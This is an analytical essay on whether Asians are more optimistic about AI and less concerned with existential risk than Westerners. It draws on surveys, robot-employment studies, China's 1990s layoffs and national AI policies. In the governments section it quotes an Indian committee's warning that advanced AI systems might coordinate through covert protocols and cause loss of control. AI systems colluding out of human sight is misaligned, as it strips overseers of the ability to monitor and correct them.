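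The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports that an average of 27 percent of people across 34 countries thought the scenario likely to happen in 2023, with India, Indonesia and China well above that average. When Ipsos asked about 2025 in late 2024, the average was 35 percent, and Asian countries again had the highest figures, led by Malaysia with 64 percent. At face value, this reverses the usual claim, because people in much of Asia seem more afraid of losing control of AI than people in the West.

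The main reason for doubt is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. For example, suppose that 30 percent of people in each of two countries sincerely expect a rogue AI. If 5 percent of people in one country and 30 percent in the other say yes to anything, and everyone else answers sincerely, a pollster will record 34 percent agreement in the first country and 51 percent in the second.

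Ipsos also asked whether an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2025, which gives a way to check for this. No astronomer had predicted a serious impact, so a large share of respondents calling one likely would suggest that many were inclined to call any event likely.

| Country | Rogue AI likely | Asteroid likely | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 64% | 45% | 19 |
| Indonesia | 54% | 48% | 6 |
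| India | 53% | 51% | 2 |
| Philippines | 51% | 45% | 6 |
| Thailand | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Singapore | 36% | 22% | 14 |
| South Korea | 35% | 16% | 19 |
| France | 35% | 15% | 20 |
| Germany | 34% | 15% | 19 |
| United States | 34% | 19% | 15 |
| China | 32% | 17% | 15 |
| Britain | 27% | 10% | 17 |
| Japan | 21% | 9% | 12 |

In India, 53 percent of respondents expected havoc from a rogue AI, but 51 percent also expected an asteroid to hit the Earth and 53 percent expected aliens to visit, so the rogue AI figure is almost useless as a measure of belief about AI. Some Malaysians also expected an asteroid to hit, but far fewer than expected havoc from a rogue AI, so more of their concern may be about AI itself.

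Across the nine Asian countries in the survey, an average of 43 percent of respondents expected a rogue AI and 31 percent expected an asteroid strike. The averages across the 15 Western countries were 29 percent and 15 percent. Asian respondents were therefore more likely to expect a rogue AI, but the gap between the regions was slightly wider for asteroids. Subtracting the asteroid average from the rogue AI average leaves 12 points in Asia and about 14 in the West, a difference too small to support a claim about either region.

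Subtraction is only a rough correction. Small space rocks hit the Earth all the time, so a well-informed person could sincerely call an asteroid strike likely. Some anxious people may also expect every kind of disaster, so subtracting their answers removes sincere fear along with careless agreement. Even so, readers can't conclude from the raw figures that Asians fear loss of control more, or from the corrected ones that they fear it less.

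Among the Asian countries surveyed, Japan had the smallest share of respondents who called a rogue AI likely. Fifty-two percent called it unlikely, and the remaining 27 percent gave neither answer. Japan also had the joint-lowest figure for asteroids, so Japanese respondents may be reluctant to predict unusual events rather than unconcerned about AI. In China 61 percent called a rogue AI unlikely, compared with 46 percent of Americans, although almost the same share in each country called it likely. As in the student survey, Chinese respondents more often rejected the idea outright, while more Americans were undecided.

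The Chinese figure had fallen by 16 points in a year, from 48 percent. Over the same year, the share of Chinese respondents who expected an asteroid strike fell by 19 points, and the share who expected a new pandemic fell by 12. Either Chinese respondents had become less willing to predict disasters in general, or Ipsos had reached a different mix of people. The fall is therefore weak evidence that government messaging or better experience of chatbots had changed attitudes to AI.

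These are also the latest results available on rogue AI. Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) covers 30 countries, not including China, and its AI questions are about jobs. The rogue AI results therefore predate the break-in at Hugging Face by more than a year and a half.

### Who answers, and in which words

Most of these surveys ran online, and online samples represent some countries better than others. According to Ipsos, its online samples in Japan, South Korea, the United States and most of Europe are representative of adults under 75. Its samples in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are more urban, better educated or richer than the population. In India it interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 respondents in person, but they all lived in towns or cities and came from the better-off social classes. The results therefore probably include few poor farmers from Indonesia or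 India.

The people missing from these samples are probably less optimistic about AI. Pew Research Center, which interviewed people face to face in India and Indonesia, found that people with less education were generally more concerned and less excited about AI than people with more. In many countries, people who were online almost constantly were the most excited. Online panels therefore probably exaggerate optimism in the poorer Asian countries and make the gap with the West look wider than it is. This bias can't explain optimism in South Korea, where the online sample is representative and Pew's telephone survey also found little concern.

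Many people who do answer know little about AI. Pew found that only 14 percent of Indians had heard or read a lot about it, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Someone who has barely heard of AI can still answer a question about its dangers, but the answer may depend heavily on the question's wording.

Translation can change how a survey question sounds. The Peking University researchers rendered "transformative AI", a term for AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, with a Chinese phrase meaning "frontier AI", because more Chinese people use it. But a frontier model is one of the most advanced available, and it need not have the enormous consequences that define transformative AI. "Rogue" is also hard to translate. A translator could choose a word that means "out of control", which might describe a faulty machine,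 or one that means "rebellious", which suggests a machine with plans of its own. Choices like these could easily produce a difference of a few points between countries.

Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey. The students' answers are some evidence against this, because their greatest worry about AI was surveillance, which their government uses extensively.

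### What people raise by themselves

Asking people about rogue AI makes them think of it, so their answers can't measure its salience, or how readily it comes to mind unprompted. Commentators are referring to salience when they say that Asians rarely talk about existential risk.

A better test would start with an open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", and mention extinction only later. Suppose 3 percent of people in Jakarta and 15 percent in Boston brought up human extinction unprompted, but half of the people in each city agreed that it was possible when asked. The belief would be equally common in both cities, but a visitor would hear about it much more often in Boston.

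Public First's 2026 poll comes closest to such a test. Slightly more than a third of respondents included the development of AI among their biggest worries for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that loss of human control was among the most common fears about AI, and that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The poll covered 15 countries, including Japan, Singapore, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, but not China.

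Zhang and Johnson don't break those fears down by country, so they could have come mostly from Americans or mostly from Indonesians. They do report general feeling about AI's effect on society by country. People in the United States and Canada were the most negative, while Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most positive. Two of those four most positive countries are outside Asia, and neither Japan nor Singapore is among them, so national income may matter more than region.

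The surveys clearly support only one of the three claims that commentators treat as one, the claim about optimism. That optimism is strongest in China and much weaker in Japan. Lower belief in existential risk is plausible for China, but no comparable evidence has turned up for Asia as a whole. If Asians do talk less about existential risk, the more likely reason is that fewer people and institutions around them bring it up. A good explanation also has to fit India and South Korea, where people have high hopes for AI and also worry seriously about it.

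## Whether different experiences of automation and job loss explain the gap

One possible reason for Asian optimism about AI is that machines treated Asian workers better in the past. The argument has four steps:

1. Western workers met automation together with factory closures.
2. Asian workers met it together with rapid growth.
3. Memories like these shape how people feel about AI.
4. People who distrust AI are readier to believe that it could end humanity.

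The contrast fits the United States and Japan but not China, where many workers lost their jobs to robots and market reforms had already put more than 24 million people out of work. There is also very little evidence that people who fear for their jobs go on to fear human extinction.

### What robots did to jobs in four countries

The Western half of the argument is about deindustrialisation, a lasting fall in a place's manufacturing employment and the social effects of that fall. Economists study how much of this robots caused by comparing places that were more and less exposed to them.

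Economists test whether robots hurt jobs and pay by checking whether towns more exposed to robots did worse. Suppose a country's carmakers have 10 robots per thousand workers and its food companies have 1. A town with 30 percent of its workers in cars and 70 percent in food has an exposure of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 robots per thousand workers. A town that only makes food has an exposure of 1. To keep a local boom or slump from distorting the result, economists use each town's mix of industries from before most of the robots arrived, and they often predict the spread of robots from their spread in the same industries abroad.

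Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs*, used this method on American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. According to the final figures reported by MIT Sloan, each extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points. That came to about 400,000 lost jobs, well under one percent of American employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that the places most exposed to robots were mostly not the ones most exposed to imports from China and Mexico. Many Americans who remember a factory closing may therefore be remembering the effects of foreign competition rather than robots.

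German workers had a milder experience. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared 402 localities between 1994 and 2014. Robots removed factory jobs there at about half the American rate, but service companies added enough jobs to make up for the loss. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a better job. The harm fell mainly on young people, who started out in services because factories were hiring less. Workers who had to leave their plants lost a good deal of income.

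In Japan, robots seem to have created jobs. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses prices for each type of robot from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots became much cheaper and assembly robots less so, so vehicle makers saved more than electronics companies. When robots became 1 percent cheaper for an industry, it bought 1.54 percent more of them and employed 0.44 percent more people. Lower costs let companies cut prices and sell more, and the extra production needed more workers than the robots had replaced.

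China's experience looks more like that of the United States. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) followed the same people from 2010 to 2016 as robots spread through their cities. An increase in robot exposure of one standard deviation, measured across cities and years, lowered a person's chance of having a job by 5 percentage points, or about 7 percent, and hourly pay by 8 percent. People who kept their jobs worked 8 percent longer, so their annual earnings stayed about the same. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn alone replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016.

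| Country | Years | Effect of more robots on employment | Who felt it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | After 1990 | Down 1.6% per robot per 1,000 workers | Workers at all levels of education |
| Germany | 1994–2014 | No measurable change in total | Young people starting work |
| Japan | 1978–2017 | Up 2.2% per robot per 1,000 workers | Manufacturing workers, who gained |
| China | 2010–2016 | Down about 7% per standard deviation | Less educated, male and older workers |

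Adachi and colleagues present the American figure in the table as the counterpart to their own. The Chinese figure uses a different unit, so only its direction can be compared with the others.

Japan's experience with robots was also peculiar, according to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, because the country adopted them very early and made its own. Neither was true of China. Yet Ipsos found the Chinese far more excited about AI than the Japanese, the opposite of what one would expect from their experiences with robots.

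A defender of the argument could reply that these methods miss national growth, because they compare cities within a country and so leave out anything that lifted every city at once. A Chinese welder might have earned less than he would have without robots and still have earned much more than his father did. That is a fair point, but it would make growth the source of his optimism and automation something he put up with.

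### Living with robots and running short of workers

Robots are also less common in Asian factories than the argument implies. The International Federation of Robotics counted 131 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in Asia in 2024, compared with 204 in North America and 267 in Western Europe, though the figure varies greatly within Asia.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
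|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 |
| Singapore | 818 |
| Germany | 449 |
| Japan | 446 |
| United States | 307 |
| China | 166 |

China has about two million industrial robots, far more than any other country, but they are spread over a huge manufacturing workforce. The number of robots per worker is rising quickly. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of installations worldwide and 20 percent more than the year before.

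South Korea's experience suggests that living alongside robots does not make people relaxed about machines. The country has more industrial robots per worker than any other, and its people are excited about AI, but they are also much more afraid than Americans of losing their jobs to it.

Ageing better explains why robots might seem harmless in East Asia. A robot that fills a vacancy nobody applied for doesn't threaten anyone's job, and the robotics federation expects labour shortages to keep driving Chinese demand for robots. But youth unemployment in China is close to 17 percent. Factories can run short of welders while graduates can't find office work, which is what today's AI does best. A shrinking workforce may therefore ease worries about industrial robots but not about chatbots. Workers in South Korea are afraid even though that country is also ageing fast.

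### Xiagang and the "last bus"

The largest wave of layoffs in recent Chinese history came from the restructuring of state enterprises and had little to do with automation. By 1997 the government had decided to keep its strategic enterprises and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, Zilan Qian writes in a May 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk. The layoffs were so unusual that they got their own name, xiagang, literally "stepping down from the post".

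The north-east, China's old industrial heartland, suffered most. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. State enterprises had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, so many families lost almost everything they relied on. The government set up re-employment centres and gave tax breaks to companies that hired laid-off workers, but the money was often too little or never came. In one city, an official embezzled the subsidies of 556 people.

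Market reform, rather than automation, caused the xiagang layoffs, and most of China's robots arrived after 2010. But the layoffs are still a serious problem for the argument that living through mass industrial job loss makes people distrust economic change, because a great many Chinese people lived through them.

Qian argues that they learned instead to join in change quickly. While the north-east collapsed, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Neighbours' fortunes also diverged, and people attributed this to talent and effort. In rural Liaoning, a north-eastern province, villagers told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find well-paid work abroad. Officials described each reform as inevitable. If change can't be stopped and nobody will rescue those it leaves behind, it makes sense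 to join in at once. Xiang called this the "last bus" mentality, in which people treat every opportunity as their last.

Around 2000, people saw learning English as their last chance to avoid falling behind, and crowds filled stadiums to shout English phrases. Later, people saw learning to code the same way. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

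A foreign visitor would probably have seen enthusiasm in those queues. A pollster probably would have too, because people who love AI and people who dread falling behind can both sincerely say that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. According to figures Qian cites, 95 percent of respondents are willing to accept AI and 49 percent believe it will replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44 percent of them held both views.

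Other evidence fits this account:

- In a survey by Tencent and Fudan University, reported by 刘 (2026), in *AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take our jobs?"), 62 percent worried about losing out to people who understand AI better. The headline finding was that this worried people more than losing out to AI itself.
- In The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), most of the Chinese workers interviewed felt some anxiety. A designer who admitted to being worried said the only way forward was to keep learning and make AI work for him.
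- An earlier version of the Chinese robot study, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, found that families more exposed to robots invested 24 percent more in their children's after-school activities. They also borrowed 10 percent more, which kept up their spending as jobs and wages fell.

The robot study is the most persuasive of these because it relies on what families reported doing, not on how they felt about technology. But anxious parents in Ohio or Bavaria might pay for tutors too. Dauth and colleagues found that German teenagers in areas with more robots chose university over vocational training more often, which xiagang cannot explain.

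The larger difficulty is that almost any result would fit the last-bus account. If Chinese people say they like AI, their answer can be read as disguised fear, and if they say they fear it, that also supports the account. Qian does accept that some of the enthusiasm is real, especially among people who did well out of the 1990s. To separate the two groups, a pollster could ask people how they would feel if AI stopped advancing tomorrow for everyone. Enthusiasts would be sorry, while people who embrace AI only for fear of being left behind would be relieved.

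The survey of students at Peking University and Tsinghua University hints at this. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 35 percent supported a worldwide pause in developing large AI systems, so at least 15 percent held both views.

The last-bus mentality could affect existential-risk framing without making anyone less afraid. Warnings about extinction usually come with a demand to slow down or stop, and they make little sense to people who don't believe stopping is possible. Qian contrasts Americans who call for a pause with Chinese workers in the 1990s, who had no say in what happened to them. Someone with that history might privately think AI is very dangerous but see no point in talking about it. This would help explain why existential risk comes up less in Chinese conversation, but not why elite students in an anonymous survey were less likely than Americans to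 believe in it, or why there is optimism in India and South Korea, which had no xiagang.

### How worried Asian workers are now

Fear of losing one's job to AI is at least as common in the large Asian countries as in the United States. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports 2025 surveys in which people said whether they feared that AI could someday eliminate their job. In the United States 45 percent agreed, compared with 47 percent in China and about two-thirds in South Korea and India. Almost a third of Indians agreed strongly, more than twice the share anywhere else. S&P Global suggests that India's many jobs in coding and call centres may be the reason.

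Some of the Indian figure probably reflects acquiescence bias, which seemed strong among Indians in the Ipsos survey. This objection is weaker for the South Korean figure, because South Koreans were about as unlikely as Germans to predict an asteroid strike.

Measures of job anxiety in China vary widely with the question asked. Wei cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which the share worried about AI taking jobs fell from 60.5 percent to 39.4 percent in 2025. The most common worry was that people who rely on AI too much will lose their own abilities. But ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a September 2025 Tencent Research Institute survey in which nearly 80 percent worried that AI would make their professional skills less valuable. These results are compatible, since people can expect to keep their jobs but also expect those jobs to pay less.

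Poll answers also depend on whether people are thinking about themselves or their country. Chinese people and Americans are about equally afraid for their own jobs, yet Ipsos found the Chinese more than twice as likely to expect AI to create many jobs nationally. This fits Qian's view that Chinese people can approve of a change on the nation's behalf while dreading what it will do to them. A poll about AI's effect on "society" will therefore make China look much calmer than a poll about "my job". The pattern seems reversed in Britain, where King's College London found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's effect on the economy and somewhat fewer about their own work.

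Anecdotes about attitudes to work can be misleading too. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) describes reactions to Seedance, a Chinese video generator. After it generated a video of a fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise, Hollywood writers said their jobs were becoming obsolete. In China many people were proud, and the director Jia Zhangke made a short film with it. Some of that pride was surely in a Chinese product that had frightened Hollywood. Chinese performers whose own work was at stake were less pleased. According to ChinaTalk, several well-known voice actors publicly protested in March 2026 against companies that had copied their voices without permission.

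Layoffs are also becoming more visible. Fortune (2026) reported in August that large Chinese technology companies had been cutting and restructuring jobs much as their American rivals had. It quoted the economist Eswar Prasad, who expects AI to raise productivity but thinks it could severely disrupt employment and harm social stability.

### Physical work and the Hangzhou ruling

AI might still seem less threatening in China because fewer people there have desk jobs and employers need a legal reason to dismiss anyone.

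ChinaTalk's rough estimate is that about 72 percent of Chinese workers do physical work, compared with 47 percent of Americans. The Chinese figure is farm workers plus an outside count of more than 400 million blue-collar workers. The American figure combines official categories for service jobs (16 percent), construction and natural resources (9 percent), and production and transport (12 percent), plus an allowance of about 10 points for shop staff. A different allowance would move the American figure by several points but wouldn't close the gap.

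Chinese people are as anxious as Americans, although this difference should make them less anxious on average, since a chatbot threatens a bricklayer's job less than an accountant's. S&P Global also found that education and income made little difference to how threatened people felt. Its samples included only internet users, so manual work may still make people less anxious among the farmers and labourers whom online polls never reach. Automation also threatens some physical jobs. Chinese drivers have held scattered protests against robotaxis, and Xinhua, the state news agency, at first compared opponents of self-driving cars to people who smashed knitting machines.

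Workers have some legal protection, but it is limited. In Hangzhou, a financial technology company told a quality assurance worker that AI could take over his work. It offered him a post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and fired him when he refused. He won at arbitration and in two courts, and the company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan. The April 2026 ruling and a Beijing arbitration decision from December 2025 both found that an employer may not dismiss someone simply because AI can do the job more cheaply.

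These decisions don't bind other judges in the way an American precedent would. But authorities marked both as "representative cases" and state media publicised them, so employers and lower courts know what the government wants. Commenters quoted in ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* complained that Chinese labour law didn't punish employers severely enough. Workers can't put much pressure on employers through unions, because the state runs all the legal ones.

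Protection against dismissal can't explain much of the gap between Asia and the West. The decisions came after nearly all the surveys and news studies that show this gap. The general rule that employers must justify a dismissal is older, but much of the world has it, and the United States is the exception. At most, this rule could help explain why Americans are gloomier than both the Chinese and continental Europeans.

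Official policy has since become more cautious. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, reports that on 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence" over how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI. He says such a clear call to slow adoption is new, although the government still wants AI to spread. Chinese leaders evidently no longer assume that the public will welcome AI at any speed.

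### From losing a job to fearing extinction

Even if Western workers did have worse memories of automation, this would explain the gap only if those memories made them more willing to believe in existential risk. There are two opposite views of how such memories might affect that belief.

Losing work to automation could make people either more or less receptive to warnings about existential risk. A worker whose company promised that new software would help him, and then replaced him with it, may stop trusting technology companies and be more inclined to believe that they are careless about bigger dangers too. But someone worried about next month's rent could also have little attention left for a disaster that may never happen. He may even suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

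Comparing countries gives little support to either view. The table shows S&P Global's results on jobs beside two measures from other surveys. The first is GlobeScan's figure for young adults who call AI's dangers very serious. The second is the difference between the share of Ipsos respondents who said a rogue AI was likely and the share who said an asteroid strike was likely.

| Country | Afraid AI could eliminate own job | AI's dangers "very serious" (young adults) | Rogue AI minus asteroid |
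|---|---|---|---|
| India | 68% | 40% | 2 points |
| South Korea | 67% | 21% | 19 points |
| China | 47% | 13% | 15 points |
| United States | 45% | 40% | 15 points |

Indians and South Koreans are equally afraid for their jobs but differ greatly, and in opposite directions, on the other two measures. Chinese people and Americans are also about equally afraid for their jobs, and equally likely to expect a rogue AI once their answers about asteroids are subtracted, but young Americans are three times as likely to call AI's dangers very serious. In these four countries, fear of job loss is a poor predictor of fear of AI in general, though four countries are too few to settle the matter and the surveys reached different people in different years.

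A proper test needs each person's answers about both job losses and a rogue AI, which Ipsos collected in a late 2024 survey. A researcher with the individual answers could check, in Korea and in the US, whether people who expected job losses were more likely to expect a rogue AI too. They would also have to use the survey's asteroid question to correct for acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, which would make the two fears look related even if they weren't.

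In Allaham and colleagues' figures, American newspapers reported more socioeconomic harms and more system failures than Indian ones did, so stories about jobs don't seem to displace stories about other harms. But American newspapers report more harms of every kind, so this may only reflect a general preference for negative stories.

The kind of job someone has may affect their belief in existential risk more than how worried they are about losing it. The argument for existential risk begins with an AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can. A programmer who expects AI to replace her already accepts that premise and only has to be persuaded of the others. Losing a welding job to a robot arm gives someone no reason to accept it, because a robot arm can't do research or make plans. Past factory layoffs are therefore a poor explanation for belief in existential risk, in the West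 or anywhere else. AI's threat to office work is a much better explanation, and it is recent enough to fit the sharp decline in Americans' opinion of AI over the past two years.

By that reasoning, belief in existential risk should spread in Asia as AI takes on more office work, starting with young graduates in Seoul, Bengaluru and Beijing. The last-bus mentality would work against this. Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy told ChinaTalk that most people are stuck worrying that someone who knows OpenClaw will get hired instead of them. People in that position compare themselves with their colleagues, who are much more immediate rivals than a superintelligent machine.

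### A test inside China

Comparing China's north-east with the Pearl River Delta could help test these explanations. The two regions share a national government, a school curriculum and a censored press, but the north-east's economy collapsed in the 1990s while the Delta's boomed. If bad memories of job loss make people distrust AI, and that distrust makes them believe AI could cause human extinction, people in Shenyang, in the north-east, should worry more than people in Guangzhou, in the Delta, about both AI in general and extinction. If the last-bus account is right, and job loss leads people to use AI for fear of falling behind, people in the two cities should be about equally keen to use it, but those in Shenyang should more often give that fear as their reason.

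S&P Global divides its Chinese results by age, not by region. Age can partly substitute for region, because Chinese people who were 55 or older in 2025 were in their late twenties or older when the worst layoffs came. In that group, 55 percent feared that AI could eliminate their job, compared with 47 percent of all Chinese respondents. Among Americans 55 or older, 35 percent had this fear, and young Americans worried most.

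This is what one would expect if xiagang had left a lasting fear of losing work, but it isn't strong evidence. S&P Global surveyed 1,000 people in China, so if a fifth of them were over 55, chance alone could move that group's figure by about seven points. Older South Koreans never went through xiagang, yet 67 percent of them also feared for their jobs. They did live through mass layoffs after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, so memories of layoffs could contribute to the fear in both countries. The survey didn't ask about extinction.

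A regional difference would be harder to find if, as Qian argues, the last-bus mentality began in the north-east and then spread to every class and region. Some cultural difference remains. Since the 2010s, north-eastern writers and directors have produced bleak novels and films about the layoffs, while stories on Chinese television are more often about people who got rich. Migration also makes regions harder to compare. The north-east's share of China's population fell from 8.7 percent in 1990 to 7.9 percent in 2016, while the population of the Pearl River Delta more than doubled during the 1990s. Some people now working in Guangzhou grew up in families that xiagang ruined, so a pollster would need to ask where respondents and their parents lived in 1998.

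## Whether treating AI as a tool of national development explains the gap

Governments across Asia present AI mainly as a means to national growth, modernisation and better public services. This development framing might leave less room for talk of extinction, for any of three reasons:

1. Governments promote AI as growth policy, and other people then discuss it on those terms.
2. People who have seen technology improve their lives expect AI to improve them further.
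3. People who face poverty, poor health care or an ageing population give little thought to a catastrophe that may never happen.

These reasons partly explain optimism about AI, in Asia and elsewhere, but they explain much less about how widely existential risk is discussed. Officials in China, India and Japan have written little about existential risk in their AI plans, but Western governments have endorsed a declaration on AI that never uses the word "risk". Young people in India and Indonesia are also about as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious.

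### What governments promise, and which dangers they list

China has set the most ambitious targets. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or the AI+ plan, covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Star described this as AI penetrating more than 70 percent of Chinese society, which overstates the target. The State Council counts AI-powered phones and computers as smart devices, so replacing an old phone with an AI-powered one may count toward the target.

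India's government ties AI to its goal of becoming a developed country by 2047, a century after independence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a committee to work out how to govern AI. The ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describes hopes for better diagnosis in rural clinics, lessons in local languages and help for farmers in a changing climate. One of the committee's seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal.

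Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, calls the government's approach permissive compared with the European Union's, which sets detailed limits and obligations. The first national plan under the law, the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and presents AI as an answer to population decline, weak investment and stagnant wages. The government published *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* in July 2026.

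In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began with Britain's AI safety summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". In their declaration, participants supported wider access to AI, worker training and economic growth (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

The table shows the dangers that officials listed in each text, and the wording that comes closest to loss of control.

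| Official text | Dangers listed | Closest wording to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI+ plan, August 2025 | Opaque models, false answers, biased algorithms | Development should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| India's guidelines, November 2025 | Malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, threats to national security | "Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety" |
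| Japan's first plan, December 2025 | Errors, bias, crime, dependence, loss of privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks | AI "control functions", for use against disinformation |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Only unspecified "security aspects" | None |
| Japan's second plan, July 2026 | Chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility, effects on jobs, autonomous cyberattacks | Standards that build "control functions" into AI models |

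None of these lists includes extinction. India's committee came closest, warning that advanced systems might coordinate with one another through covert protocols and cause "disruptive loss of control". It wanted audit trails and a human check on critical decisions. But its stated concern was public order and safety, so it is unclear whether the committee had extinction in mind, as it is with Xi Jinping's remark about keeping AI under human control.

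Shorter versions of the guidelines also leave out loss of control. The committee's own ten-point overview mentions the other five categories of risk but not this one. When the Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, summarised the guidelines, it gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of risks. A later summary from the Press Information Bureau included the principle that people should "retain meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible", but presented it as good practice, without saying there what might happen otherwise. An Indian reporter working from press releases could easily miss that a government committee had listed loss of control as a risk.

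Critics of the guidelines didn't raise existential risk either. In The Wire, an Indian news site, they objected that the government had put speed ahead of precaution, but they asked for a constitutional basis for the rules, stronger protection against surveillance and discrimination, and binding duties for high-risk systems. Both the government and these critics were talking about harms that already happen to citizens.

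That focus comes partly from the committee's method. It wants India to assess risks from "empirical evidence of harm" and to build a national database of AI incidents. This works well for biased hiring software, because every rejected applicant could provide a record, but no one would survive an extinction to use a record of it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, similarly put benefits before risk reduction at the summit. He says in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* that once people "honestly harness the benefits of AI", they must also find ways to reduce the risks. A government can correct its mistakes later when it takes that approach to deepfakes, but people who fear extinction think the first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it. The method doesn't exclude loss of control completely, since the committee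 also recommended foresight research, and an event like the break-in at Hugging Face would presumably qualify for the database.

### Western signatures on the New Delhi declaration

If development framing explained the regional gap, we would expect Western governments to use it less than Asian governments do. But the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the European Union endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which uses that framing, as did China, India, Japan and South Korea. Signing committed them to little, since the declaration's projects are voluntary, but none of them insisted that it include a sentence about risk, let alone catastrophe.

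Some Western leaders promote AI while also talking about its dangers. Ursula von der Leyen, for example, promotes AI in Europe but also repeated the warning about human extinction from AI to the European Parliament in 2023. Western readers hear about both growth and extinction, so a government's enthusiasm for growth can't be enough to keep extinction out of the news.

In Southeast Asia, Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Cambodia and Myanmar are on India's published list of endorsers, but Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam are not. Yet people in Malaysia and Thailand are more excited about AI than people in Singapore. Singapore has also lent its name to an AI safety research agenda that discusses loss of control at length, so its government evidently considers that subject compatible with promoting AI.

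China is where official promotion is most likely to shape public discussion. At the end of its AI+ plan, the State Council ordered stronger "propaganda and guidance" to build "a broad and cohesive social consensus". Piper and Pearman's newspaper study fits this, because the outlets in its China group were much less negative about AI than about other subjects, although their readers may not share that view.

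### Robotaxis, delivery drones and national pride

Many people in China may be optimistic simply because they use AI and like it. The Star reports that driverless taxis run in more than a dozen Chinese cities. Medical chatbots help patients avoid long hospital queues, and assistants in map and shopping apps suggest where to eat or which shoes to buy. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away cash and luxury cars to people who download their apps. In *The West is debating AI’s future with half the world absent*, Huang (2026) writes that China has "arguably the world's fastest AI adoption".

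Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told The New York Times, in the article The Star reprinted, that people can already feel these benefits, while dangers such as unemployment still seem remote. This is plausible for the benefits but harder to accept for unemployment, since S&P Global found Chinese people about as likely as Americans to fear losing their jobs to AI.

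Memories of earlier development may also matter. The technology writer Afra Wang recalls a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. She now shops compulsively on her phone while delivery drones fly over her apartment. To people with memories like that, Wang writes, AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel that has only ever spun forward". Life got worse for the state workers who lost their jobs in the 1990s layoffs known as xiagang, but most of them also lived to see smartphones and high-speed trains.

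National pride adds to the enthusiasm. After the video generator Seedance 2.0 alarmed Hollywood, one of the most popular hashtags on Chinese social media was about the praise the tool was getting overseas. Huang points out that companies such as Siemens and Airbnb have adopted Chinese models. Pride could make people slower to call a technology dangerous when it is also proof of their country's success. It can't explain optimism in India, though. In the foreword to India's guidelines, a senior official complains that a few global players hold most of the computing power, data and models.

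After weeks of interviewing people in China, the American journalist Jasmine Sun doubted that they were optimists about AI. She told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026 that "techno-determinist pragmatism" better described the Chinese attitude, meaning that people believe the technology is coming whatever they think of it, so they make use of it. This resembles the "last bus" mentality that Zilan Qian describes, but with less dread. People could hold either attitude without thinking AI is safe.

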